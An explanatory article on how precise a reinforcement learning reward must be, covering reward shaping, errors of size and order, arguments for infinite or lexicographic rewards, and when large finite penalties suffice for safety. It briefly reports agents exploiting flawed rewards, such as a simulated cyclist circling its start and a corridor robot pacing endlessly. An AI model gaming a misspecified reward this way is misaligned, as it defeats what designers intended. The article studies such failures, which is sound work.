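# Does a reinforcement learning agent need an exactly correct reward? Infinite values, large finite substitutes and the effect of reward errors

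## What counts as a correct reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and language models.

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent has to choose its reward values. This is easy for a board game, because the rules determine who wins. For a surgical robot, the designer has to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into numbers, which may be wrong. How large an error can be before it matters depends on what "correct reward" means, and the term has several possible meanings.

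### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a row of four cells and can move left or right. Cell 4 contains a charging dock. The step into the dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Pushing against the wall at the left end gives a reward of −2 and leaves the robot where it was. Every other step gives a reward of −1. The states (here the cells), the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another (here each action has a certain outcome) and the rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

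A policy is a rule that says what the robot does in each cell. To compare policies one adds up the rewards over time, usually counting later ones for less, and this sum is the return. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Let γ = 0.9. A robot that always goes right receives −1, −1 and 10, so its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A robot that walks to cell 3 and then paces between cells 2 and 3 for ever receives −1 at every step. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, its return is −10. A robot that pushes against the wall for ever has a return of −20.

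The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, meaning the average over any randomness. For the robot that always goes right, cells 1, 2 and 3 have values 6.2, 8 and 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out the same framework in general form. Expected return ranks all policies, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

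### The reward hypothesis, and a doubt about infinity

The practice of writing goals as rewards rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, put forward in 2004. According to the hypothesis, any goal can be described as collecting as much reward as possible on average, where the reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step and adds up over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out five conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but they neither confirm nor refute it.

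Some goals fail the conditions. Suppose a designer wants a robot to act differently in two rooms, and accepts either left in the first and right in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are best, then each action must be best in each room, so "left in both" is also best, which the designer did not want. No reward that depends only on the present state and action avoids this. There are also broader objections to the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it as one of the three dogmas, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that living things keep several quantities, such as temperature and acidity, within bounds rather than maximising a single one.

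In *The Archimedean trap*, Samuel Alexander (2020) argues that some tasks call for infinitely valued rewards, which the real numbers cannot express. He concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human intellect. He raises and rejects the objection that a large finite number would do, so that an agent would still learn to press an infinitely valuable button if the designer set its reward at a million.

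Substituting a million for infinity gives a wrong number, but wrong numbers are common in reinforcement learning, and many of them do no harm.

### Three standards, from strict to loose

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. By the strictest standard, the proxy is correct only if it gives the same values as the true reward. By a looser standard, it only has to rank all policies in the same order. By the loosest, it only has to have the same best policy.

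The corridor example shows how much the reward can change and still meet each standard. Here are the returns of the three policies from cell 1, first under the original reward and then under five altered ones.

| Change to the reward | Go to the dock | Pace between cells 2 and 3 | Lean on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | −10 | −20 |
| Multiply every reward by 100 | 620 | −1,000 | −2,000 |
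| Potential-based shaping (potentials 10, 20, 30) | −3.8 | −20 | −30 |
| Wall push costs 0.5 instead of 2 | 6.2 | −10 | −5 |
| Add 3 to every step | 14.3 | 20 | 10 |
| Add 10 to every step right | 33.3 | 47.4 | −20 |

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant scales every return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, just as a temperature of 7 has none without a scale. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue more generally that a reward or utility number has meaning only through the preference ordering it represents. The strictest standard of correctness therefore demands more than is needed to determine behaviour.

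Scaling the rewards does not change which policy is best, but it may change how an imperfect agent behaves. Some agents choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for actions that have a larger advantage. If the degree of randomness is fixed, multiplying the rewards by 100 makes such an agent favour the best actions far more strongly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists exactly which changes to the reward preserve this kind of behaviour, and scaling is not among them.

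The third row of the table is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the practice of giving an agent extra rewards as hints along the way, which people in the field call shaping. They found a form of hint that is always safe. Assign to each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with Φ = 0 for any state that ends the task, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

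F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If cells 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 10, 20 and 30, and the dock has a potential of 0, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns a bonus of 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. The next step right earns a bonus of 7, and the step into the dock incurs a penalty of 30. The robot that always goes right now receives 7, 6 and −20 instead of −1, −1 and 10. Its return is 7 + 5.4 − 16.2 = −3.8, exactly 10 less than before. The returns of the other two policies also fall by exactly 10.

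The potentials cancel because each cell the robot passes through adds its discounted potential on arrival and subtracts the same amount on departure. Only the negative of the starting cell's potential is left, and it is the same for every policy because they all start there. The order of policies therefore stays the same, even though the rewards have changed so much that docking, the robot's goal, now looks like a punishment.

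Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that if the potentials equal the best achievable values, the shaped task has value zero everywhere. In the corridor those potentials are 6.2, 8 and 10. Every step right then earns 0, and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward (−2.62 for a push on the wall). The agent need not look ahead, and the best policy is the same. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, helps to explain why shaping is so harmless by proving that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that has the plain rewards but starts with different estimates of how good each action is.

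Other kinds of hints carry no such guarantee. The last row of the table gives a reward of 10 for every step right and no extra penalty for a step left, and pacing now scores 47.4 against 33.3 for docking. Klassen describes a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

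Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. With γ = 0.9, an extra 3 per step adds 30. In a task that can end, a positive constant favours the policies that take longest to finish. The robot that docks receives the extra 3 three times, while the one that paces receives it for ever, so pacing has the higher return, 20 against 14.3. This happens with any constant above about 2.2. In terms of potential-based shaping, an extra 3 per step is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −30, but the dock must keep a potential of 0. To preserve the order of the policies, the step into the dock must therefore add 30 instead of 3, which is the return from receiving 3 per step for ever. The three returns then become 36.2, 20 and 10, in their original order.

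Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than scaling or potential-based shaping may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the task. This qualification matters because designers usually do. The change in the fourth row of the table is neither scaling nor shaping. It reverses the order of the two bad policies, and so fails the second standard, but going to the dock is still best.

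Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for meeting the loosest standard, keeping the same best policies, in a known MDP. There must be some assignment of values Ψ(s) to the states such that, for every action, the new reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state is at most Ψ(s). The two must be equal for the actions that were best before and for no others. When the reward for pushing the wall is −0.5 instead of the correct −2, the old values 6.2, 8 and 10 work as Ψ. Pushing the wall gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 5.08, which is below 6.2, so the best policy doesn't change. By the same calculation, the reward for pushing the wall could even be positive without changing the best policy, as long as it stayed below +0.62.

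The loosest standard is enough for an agent that reliably finds the best policy. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often do not find it, and that it may therefore be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. A robot whose training stops halfway will end up with a lower-ranked policy, so it matters whether the reward ranks those policies correctly too.

### Errors of size and errors of order

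If we add an open staircase beside the corridor, the robot can reach the dock, stay in the corridor with a flat battery, or fall down the stairs. In this example, the true rewards for these outcomes are 10, 0 and −100.

A designer who writes 10, 0 and −20 makes a size error, because the proxy ranks the outcomes correctly but gets the distances between them wrong. Writing 10, −5 and −1 is an order error, because the proxy then ranks the fall above the flat battery.

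A size error makes no difference if the robot can pick any outcome with certainty, but it can change the robot's choice when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a short cut past the stairs leads to the dock nine times in ten and to a fall once in ten, and the only alternative is to stay put. The true average reward for the short cut is 9 − 10 = −1, so the robot should stay. Under the proxy the average is 9 − 2 = 7, so the robot takes the short cut.

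The size error changes the break-even risk, which is the chance of falling at which the short cut is worth exactly as much as staying. With the true rewards, this risk is 1 in 11. With a fall at −20, it is 1 in 3, which makes the robot reckless. With a fall at −1,000,000, it is about 1 in 100,000, and the robot will refuse short cuts that the designer would want it to take. If a fall really were infinitely bad, the break-even risk would be zero, and any finite value would set it too high, as −20 does. Whether this affected the robot's behaviour would depend on how small the risks in its surroundings were.

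The order error, by contrast, can change the robot's choice even when no gamble is involved. While the way to the dock is open, the robot docks and the error goes unnoticed. If the way is blocked, the robot chooses the stairs over a flat battery. Multiplying the proxy by a positive constant does not help, because the fall still gets a higher reward than the flat battery.

The distinction also matters for how designers obtain rewards, which they often do by showing people two pieces of behaviour and asking which is better. If the answers are perfectly consistent, designers learn the order but nothing directly about the distances. Skalse and colleagues observe that this is not enough information to find the best policy where outcomes are uncertain. But if people err more often when two options are close in value, and err in a known pattern, designers can also infer the distances from how often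 they err.

### Two meanings of "needed for AGI"

Alexander's conclusion is about whether a training method can produce general intelligence at all. Bowling and colleagues explain why such a conclusion matters. If every goal amounts to maximising reward, and if intelligence is, in John McCarthy's definition, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. A task that no reward can express would leave a gap in this argument. In this sense, an exact reward is "needed" if agents trained without one would not become generally capable.

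The other sense concerns what the agent does with its abilities, not how intelligent it is. Alexander takes an example from a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. In cancer treatment, the patient's death should be avoided no matter what else is lost, but a designer who can write only finite numbers has to pick an arbitrary penalty for it. Bowling and colleagues likewise treat the case in which agent and designer are distinct as a separate problem, since the preferences then belong to the designer, who may observe things that the agent does not.

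The two senses differ even in the corridor. The robot that earns 10 for each step right paces endlessly between cells 2 and 3 because it has learned the layout and found the highest return available. Its abilities are sound, and a more capable learner would only have started pacing sooner.

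## Why might a task call for an infinite reward?

Small finite numbers were enough for every reward in the corridor. Alexander's argument that other tasks need infinite rewards starts with measurement. A physicist who knew only the whole numbers could not record the length of a rod longer than 1 and shorter than 2. The real numbers can express that length, but their structure does not suit everything that people might want to measure.

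### Endless steps below a ceiling

The trouble comes from the Archimedean property of the real numbers. Adding any positive real number, however small, to itself enough times gives a total above any given real number, however large. For example, steps of a thousandth pass a million after about a billion steps. So no real number is infinitely larger than another positive one.

We can't add songs or surgical procedures together, so Alexander restates the property using only comparisons. For a fixed positive margin r, x is significantly less than y if x is at most y − r. An infinite sequence of real numbers, each significantly less than the next, must eventually exceed every real number. If the sequence had an upper bound, it would have a least upper bound z. Since z − r is less than z, it would not be an upper bound, so some member of the sequence would exceed it. The next member would be at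 least r larger and would therefore exceed z, contradicting the fact that z is an upper bound.

The restated property makes sense for any collection in which some things are significantly less than others. The collection is Archimedean if every endless sequence of significant improvements eventually gets significantly above any given member. A rule that gives each thing x a real number f(x) measures the collection accurately if there is one fixed margin r > 0 such that

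x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r.

Suppose a collection contains an endless sequence of items, each significantly better than the last, and an item y that none of them significantly surpasses. An accurate measure f would assign the sequence real numbers that rise by at least some fixed r > 0 at each step but never reach f(y) + r. Numbers that rise this way eventually pass any bound, so no accurate measure exists.

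Mathematics has many collections of this kind. One is the set of rates at which an algorithm's running time can grow with its input size n. n² grows significantly more slowly than n³, which grows significantly more slowly than n⁴, and so on without end, but 2ⁿ grows faster than every one of these powers.

Alexander builds a task for an agent from another such collection, the logical theories. One series of theories starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The second theory adds an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the third adds an axiom stating that the second is consistent, and so on. Each theory is stronger than the one before it in the sense that it proves the earlier theory consistent. A further theory, with an axiom stating that the whole series taken together is consistent, is stronger than every member. The agent types out theories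 and receives applause according to their strength. Because no program can judge strength in general, Alexander also gives a version in which the agent has to attach a proof of consistency. He expects readers to find the task contrived, and replies that a machine with general intelligence could still attempt it. Mathematicians used equally contrived programs to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop.

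His more familiar examples are speculative, as he admits. There may be an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song more beautiful than all of them. John Stuart Mill held that people who know two pleasures well may refuse to give up one for any quantity of the other. In the cancer example, a robotic surgeon might have a series of bad procedures to choose from, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient.

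The proof applies only if the surgeon's series is endless. With ten bad procedures, the designer can set their rewards from −1 to −10 and the reward for the patient's death at −11, so that any two outcomes differ by at least 1. Whole numbers work this way for any finite ranked list. Alexander quotes Wang and Hammer's remark that agents usually decide between composed actions, of which there are infinitely many. There are infinitely many possible songs if they can be any length, but a program with a fixed memory and a deadline can produce only a finite, though enormous, number of them.

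### When does the lost margin matter?

Real numbers can preserve the order of even an endless series. Give song i the reward 1 − 2^(−i), so that songs 0, 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and give the best song 2. Every song then earns more than the one before it and less than the best song. This is possible for any collection whose members fit into a numbered list, as all finite pieces of sheet music do. The designer can assign the rewards one at a time, because there is always another real number between any two. An agent that picks the song with the highest reward here picks the right one, although Alexander writes that real-valued measurements of such a collection will inevitably mislead.

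The gap in reward between neighbouring songs shrinks, so that songs 20 and 21 differ by about 0.0000005. If the agent sees exact rewards and always immediately gets the song it chooses, that tiny gap works as well as a large one.

This works less well if the applause varies from one performance to the next. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the gap between songs 1 and 2 is more than twice the standard error after only two performances of each. For the gap between songs 20 and 21 to reach twice the standard error, the agent would need about 350 billion performances of each. Alexander makes a similar point about intelligence tests, where tiny measurement errors would dominate if the scores levelled off at the top. Rounding causes trouble even without noise, because in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, every song from number 25 onwards (except the best) earns exactly 1.

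The agent will also settle for song 20 if an attempt at song 21 has more than about a 1 in 2 million chance of ending in song 0. With a reward of i for song i, which keeps the steps equal, it would accept a chance of up to 1 in 21.

The small gaps also make the agent impatient. With a discount factor of 0.99, it will wait one extra step to get song 6 instead of song 5, but not to get song 7 instead of song 6. Discounting causes some of this impatience, since even with equal gaps between rewards the agent would have no reason to wait for songs beyond song 99. Alexander's red and blue button example, which he uses to argue against large finite rewards, also depends on waits that keep growing.

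### What would the designer risk?

Whether the shrinking gaps are an error depends on how much the designer would risk for each improvement. Alexander's definitions cannot settle this, because they take "significantly less" as given. Bowling and colleagues show how to compare the sizes of two improvements using preferences alone. Suppose the designer does not care whether the agent gets a coin toss between songs 21 and 0 or one between songs 20 and 1. Then moving from song 20 to song 21 is worth as much as moving from song 0 to song 1. If every improvement in the series is worth the same, the rewards must rise in equal steps, and no real number is large enough for the best song. If the designer would risk less and less for each improvement, the rewards 1 − 2^(−i) may be exactly right.

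The surgeon's rewards of −1 to −11 are accurate by Alexander's definition, but they also have a fault when outcomes are uncertain. A robot trained on them would choose a gamble with almost a 90 per cent chance of killing the patient, and procedure 1 otherwise, over carrying out procedure 10.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard theory of preferences over gambles in the 1940s. It has four axioms:

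- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which one is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
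- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued utility whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. The preferences determine this utility except for its zero and unit.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a worked example to show how the continuity axiom turns preferences into numbers. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of an outcome in between is the probability p at which a gamble, with chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, is exactly as good as that outcome.

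For example, an operation might end in full recovery, recovery with a limp, or death. A designer who would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to get rid of the limp gives the limp a utility of 0.999. But if the designer puts avoiding death above everything else, any risk of death makes a gamble between full recovery and death worse than the limp. With no risk, the gamble is a certain full recovery, which is better than the limp. No level of risk makes the gamble and the limp equally good, so no number can represent the limp's utility, and continuity fails.

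This is a better argument for infinite rewards than the one about songs, because it needs only three outcomes instead of an endless series, and because real numbers cannot even preserve the order of the designer's preferences. The designer ranks gambles by the patient's chance of survival and, where that is equal, by how likely survivors are to recover fully. On a real-valued scale, each chance of survival would need its own interval, running from "every survivor limps" to "every survivor recovers fully", and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible chances between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such scale exists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this a well-known fact about lexicographic orders, in which the first priority decides and the second only breaks exact ties.

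In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner studied what follows from the theory without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, someone who keeps the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a vector, or list of numbers. Vectors are compared lexicographically, so a later entry counts only when all earlier entries are equal. For example, (2, 0) beats (1, 1,000,000). The designer can therefore rescale each entry separately, or add any multiple of the first entry to the second, without changing the order.

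### From one gamble to a stream of rewards

An agent receives rewards along the way, not a single utility at the end. Bowling and colleagues prove that a designer can express preferences through such rewards, each depending only on the latest observation and action, if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the designer prefers future A to future B by a certain amount. If the same event t comes first in both cases, the amount must change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. For any history h, the utility u then satisfies

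u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t. This is the return from the corridor with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

The goal of turning different ways in two rooms violates the fifth axiom, and the goal of avoiding death no matter what violates continuity. Abel and colleagues point out that the completeness axiom rules out a designer who thinks happiness and justice cannot be compared, and that the independence axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk. A designer who uses an ordinary reward therefore accepts several restrictions on the goal, including the absence of infinite values.

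Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition, the Safety First axiom, under which two are enough. It singles out one disastrous outcome. Any gamble with some chance of the disaster, however small, must be worse than every gamble without it. Among the safe gambles, continuity still holds. The utility is then

- (0, v) for a safe outcome with ordinary utility v
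- (−1, 0) for the disaster.

The utility of a gamble is the average of these pairs. Suppose operation A has a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient and is otherwise worth 10. Its utility is (−0.01, 9.9). Operation B has a 2 per cent chance of killing the patient and is otherwise worth 1,000, so its utility is (−0.02, 980). A is better than B because its first entry is higher. Operation C has the same 1 per cent risk as A but is otherwise worth only 8, so its utility is (−0.01, 7.92). A is better than C because their first entries are equal and A's second entry is higher.

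In a task with many steps, the agent has to track both its chance of getting through safely and its expected reward. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has four steps and runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster whenever it leaves certain states. From one starting point, it gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward.

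Much of the usual theory carries over to lexicographic rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite task still has a single policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to choose at random. Their proof assumes that every entry is discounted, but the chance of disaster in the two-part utility is not. A more common way to handle safety is to maximise reward subject to a limit on risk. With such a limit, the best policy may have to choose at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

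Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic rewards only for goals that cannot be traded off against each other, which they think may be uncommon in practice. Whether even a patient's death should have this priority is a separate question. They add that lexicographic rewards remain hard to optimise, and that an ordinary reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it does not change.

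### Bigger number systems, or no numbers

Alexander proposes two solutions. One is to keep numerical rewards but draw them from a number system that contains infinities. Simply assigning minus infinity to the patient's death would not work, because a 1 per cent chance of death and a 99 per cent chance would both have an expected reward of minus infinity, so the robot could not tell a small risk from a large one.

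The simplest system Alexander considers is the formal Laurent series, which are sums of powers of a symbol ε, such as −3ε⁻¹ + 5 + 2ε. The symbol behaves like an infinitely small positive number, so ε⁻¹ is infinitely large and ε⁻² is infinitely larger still. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power of ε where they differ. This is a lexicographic order with infinitely many places. If death has the reward −ε⁻¹, a 1 per cent chance of it is worth −0.01ε⁻¹ and a 2 per cent chance −0.02ε⁻¹, which gives the same ranking as the two-part utility. Alexander thinks these series should be enough for the cancer problem.

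Alexander nevertheless finds these series too limited for general use. A series can contain infinitely many positive powers of ε but only finitely many negative ones, so no series is larger than all of ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on. If each value in an endless sequence is infinitely larger than the one before, the sequence eventually exceeds every series, just as repeated steps of a fixed finite size eventually exceed every real number. Alexander calls such systems semi-Archimedean. They cannot represent the strength of mathematical theories, so the agent that types out theories would face the earlier problem again, with infinite steps in place of finite ones. The objection matters little for surgery, which needs only a few levels of priority.

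The hyperreal numbers, which mathematicians use to do calculus with infinitely small quantities, do not have this limit. They can be built from endless lists of real numbers, where one list counts as larger than another if it is larger at most positions. A free ultrafilter defines what "most" means for these lists. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain ultrafilters as rules for an election with infinitely many voters. For any group of voters, either the group or everyone outside it is a majority, but not both, and the voters shared by two majorities also form a majority. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can write one down. Alexander concludes that hyperreal rewards will probably never be useful in practice, although they may help in proofs.

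Alexander considers the surreal numbers the most promising. John Conway discovered them while studying games such as Go and chess, and they contain both the Laurent series and the hyperreals. They are built in stages, without an ultrafilter. But a program would need elaborate symbolic logic to work with all but the simplest of them, and he hesitates to call them practical.

His other proposed solution, preference-based reinforcement learning, relies on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. He thinks this avoids the problem because nobody has to supply a number. But engineers commonly use the judgements to fit a reward model, a neural network that outputs a single real number, and then train the agent on that number.

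Preference-based learning runs into the same limit whenever one of its steps reduces people's judgements to a single real number. In the usual formula, the probability that people choose one option over another depends on the difference between the two rewards, and a 9 in 10 preference corresponds to a difference of about 2.2. If people preferred each song in an endless series to the one before it 9 times in 10, the model would have to make each reward about 2.2 higher than the last, and it could not place any song above them all. This gap is Alexander's fixed margin, with a value that can be measured. If people reject an outcome every time, no finite difference fits their answers exactly, and the number the network ends up with depends on details such as when training stops. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient procedure for turning preferences into rewards, but it works only for preferences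 that satisfy all five axioms, including continuity.

### Later work

Alexander's paper seems to have received little direct response in print. Bowling et al. and Shakerinava et al. work on closely related questions but do not cite it.

Alexander has since returned to the subject, mostly indirectly. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend a measure of machine intelligence to negative values and leave open whether intelligence should be a real number. Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, questions reinforcement learning as a path to AGI on different grounds and mentions other number systems for rewards only in passing.

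Alexander and Pedersen come closer to the original question. They ask whether it matters if a designer may use only the rewards 0 and 1, only whole numbers, only fractions, or all real numbers. After several years they found the problem so complicated that they narrowed their paper to comparing agents and environments that involve chance with those that do not, and left the question about rewards unanswered.

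The closest thing to new support comes from Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*. They study a measure that scores an agent by its performance across many environments. In one version, certain agents all score 0 even though some outperform others in one sense, and using hyperreal numbers for the scores removes this paradox. In their slides, Alexander and Pedersen take this as evidence that the real numbers "might be an inadequate number system" for measuring the intelligence of such agents. However, these scores are an observer's evaluation of the agent, and the agent does not learn from them.

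## When can a large finite reward replace an infinite one?

If a designer puts safety above everything else, real numbers cannot express their whole ranking. But under the loosest standard of correctness, the reward only has to make the designer's top-ranked policy optimal, and a large finite reward can do this in many tasks.

### How large is large enough?

In the surgery example, operations A, B and C had death risks of 1, 2 and 1 per cent and average ordinary values of 9.9, 980 and 7.92, and the designer preferred A, then C, then B. If the designer gives death a finite penalty W, each operation scores its ordinary value minus W times its risk of death. With W = 50,000, A, B and C score about −490, −20 and −492, so the agent picks B, the most dangerous. With W = 100,000, they score about −990, −1,020 and −992, which matches the designer's order. The agent switches from B to A at W = 97,010,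 where the penalty for B's extra risk equals its extra ordinary value. The agent picks A at every larger penalty, so setting W too high does no harm here.

The same reasoning covers any discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions. Give each policy π a safety return S(π), which the designer wants to maximise before anything else, and a task return T(π), which only breaks ties. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so there are only finitely many of them. Among those whose safety returns differ, there is therefore a smallest difference, δ. Let B be the largest difference between any two task returns. The agent trains on W times the safety reward plus the task reward, so its return is W·S(π) + T(π). Now compare two deterministic policies:

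- If π is safer than π′, its safety return is higher by at least δ, and its task return is lower by at most B. Its total is then higher by at least Wδ − B, which is positive when W > B/δ.
- If the two are equally safe, the safety terms cancel and the task return decides.

With any W above B/δ, the deterministic policies therefore have the same ranking as the designer gives them. An agent with an ordinary discounted reward never gains by choosing at random, so the top-ranked deterministic policy is also the best of all policies.

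This is consistent with the earlier result that no real-valued scale fits a lexicographic order. The safety returns of policies that choose actions at random can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so the weighted sum ranks some of these policies wrongly. These errors are harmless because they never put the wrong policy at the top.

The proof assumes that the designer discounts safety at the same rate as everything else, which makes a late disaster count as less bad than an early one. In a task that always ends, the designer can avoid this by not discounting, and the same argument applies.

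Hanif Sherali and Allen Soyster published the corresponding result for linear programming in 1983, before the idea was used in reinforcement learning. Linear programming is the problem of finding the best point in a region with flat sides. If a best point exists, at least one of the region's finitely many corners is a best point, so the corners have the same role as deterministic policies in reinforcement learning.

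### The gap that nobody knows

B is easy to bound. If the task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100, so B is at most 100. δ is harder to bound, because even a task with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, and two of them may differ very little in safety. If B is 100 and δ is one in a million, the weight has to exceed 100 million.

Switching to a lexicographic learner does not remove this difficulty. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) built agents that take several rewards in order of priority. One type estimates each action's value separately for each reward. It discards every action that falls short of the best on the first reward by more than a small tolerance, then chooses among the rest by the second reward. It needs the tolerance because learned estimates are never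 exactly equal. The proof that it finds the right policy requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which the designer generally can't know in advance. If the tolerance is too large, the agent can lose up to 1/(1 − γ) times the tolerance on the first reward, or 100 times when γ = 0.99.

Their other type of lexicographic agent adjusts its policy directly, which at each step amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the rewards. With two rewards, their conditions on the learning rates make the relative weight of the first grow without limit during training, although it is finite at every step.

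The experiments tested both types of agent on a grid with forbidden squares, where the agent moves at random one time in ten. The agent that discards actions was the safest of all those tested but never collected any reward. The agents with growing weights were about as safe as two of the competing methods and earned the most reward.

If the agent has infinitely many actions, δ may not exist. Suppose a robot can set its speed x anywhere between 0 and 1, earns a reward of x for moving, and crashes with probability x². Putting safety first would mean standing still. With a crash penalty of W, the average reward is x − Wx², which is highest at x = 1/(2W). A penalty of a million brings the robot almost to a halt, but no finite penalty stops it completely. If the probability of a crash were x/100 instead, any penalty above 100 would keep the robot's speed at exactly zero. Having infinitely many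 actions therefore rules out a finite substitute only if the benefit per unit of risk has no upper limit.

### Disaster within a known number of steps

Designers rarely know δ, but they sometimes know how quickly a mistake leads to disaster. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too fast and too close, no action can prevent the collision, even though it hasn't happened yet. They call such a state irrecoverable. The car will hit the pedestrian before it could have stopped, so an irrecoverable state can't last longer than the time it takes to brake.

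Suppose that every action has a deterministic outcome, that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that disaster always follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. After a disaster, the agent stays in the same state and receives −C at every step forever. The designer wants C to be large enough that a safe action always has a higher value than an unsafe one.

In the best case, an unsafe action gives the agent r_max for H steps before the penalty begins. Its return is then at most

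(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).

After a safe action the agent can stay safe for ever, with a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better whenever the second expression is larger, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed the values below. The last column gives the equivalent one-time penalty at the moment of disaster, which is 100 times as large.

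| Steps to disaster (H) | Penalty per step (C) | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

If the penalty begins after a delay of H = 10 steps, a penalty of about a tenth of the largest reward is enough, because it never stops. A longer delay requires a larger penalty, because the agent discounts the penalty more heavily and collects rewards for longer before it begins. The required penalty roughly doubles with every 69 extra steps, but it is finite for every H and does not depend on the layout of the task or on δ.

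This result depends on each action having a deterministic outcome. Thomas and colleagues also sketch a version for tasks with random outcomes. An action counts as safe if, with the best choices afterwards, the probability of ever reaching disaster is below p. They assume that every other action leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. The required penalty has qγ^H − p in its denominator.

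With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and p = 1 per cent, C has to exceed about 1.2 if the other actions carry a risk of at least 50 per cent. It has to exceed 121 if they carry at least 2 per cent, and about 1,160 at 1.2 per cent. Below roughly 1.1 per cent, the formula gives no valid penalty. The value of q can be larger than p unless some action's risk lies right at p. Thomas and colleagues remark that it never can, which would leave their formula without any valid penalty. The formula is useful when a clear gap separates the safe actions from the dangerous ones, so a task that involves chance again requires something like δ.

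Their practical agent learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict 10 steps ahead, and recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards so far. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, counting a fall (or, for one robot, its head touching the ground) as the disaster. The agent earned at least as much reward as several earlier safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the accidents during training. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer accidents but slower progress on the task, even though in the proof any penalty above the bound works equally well.

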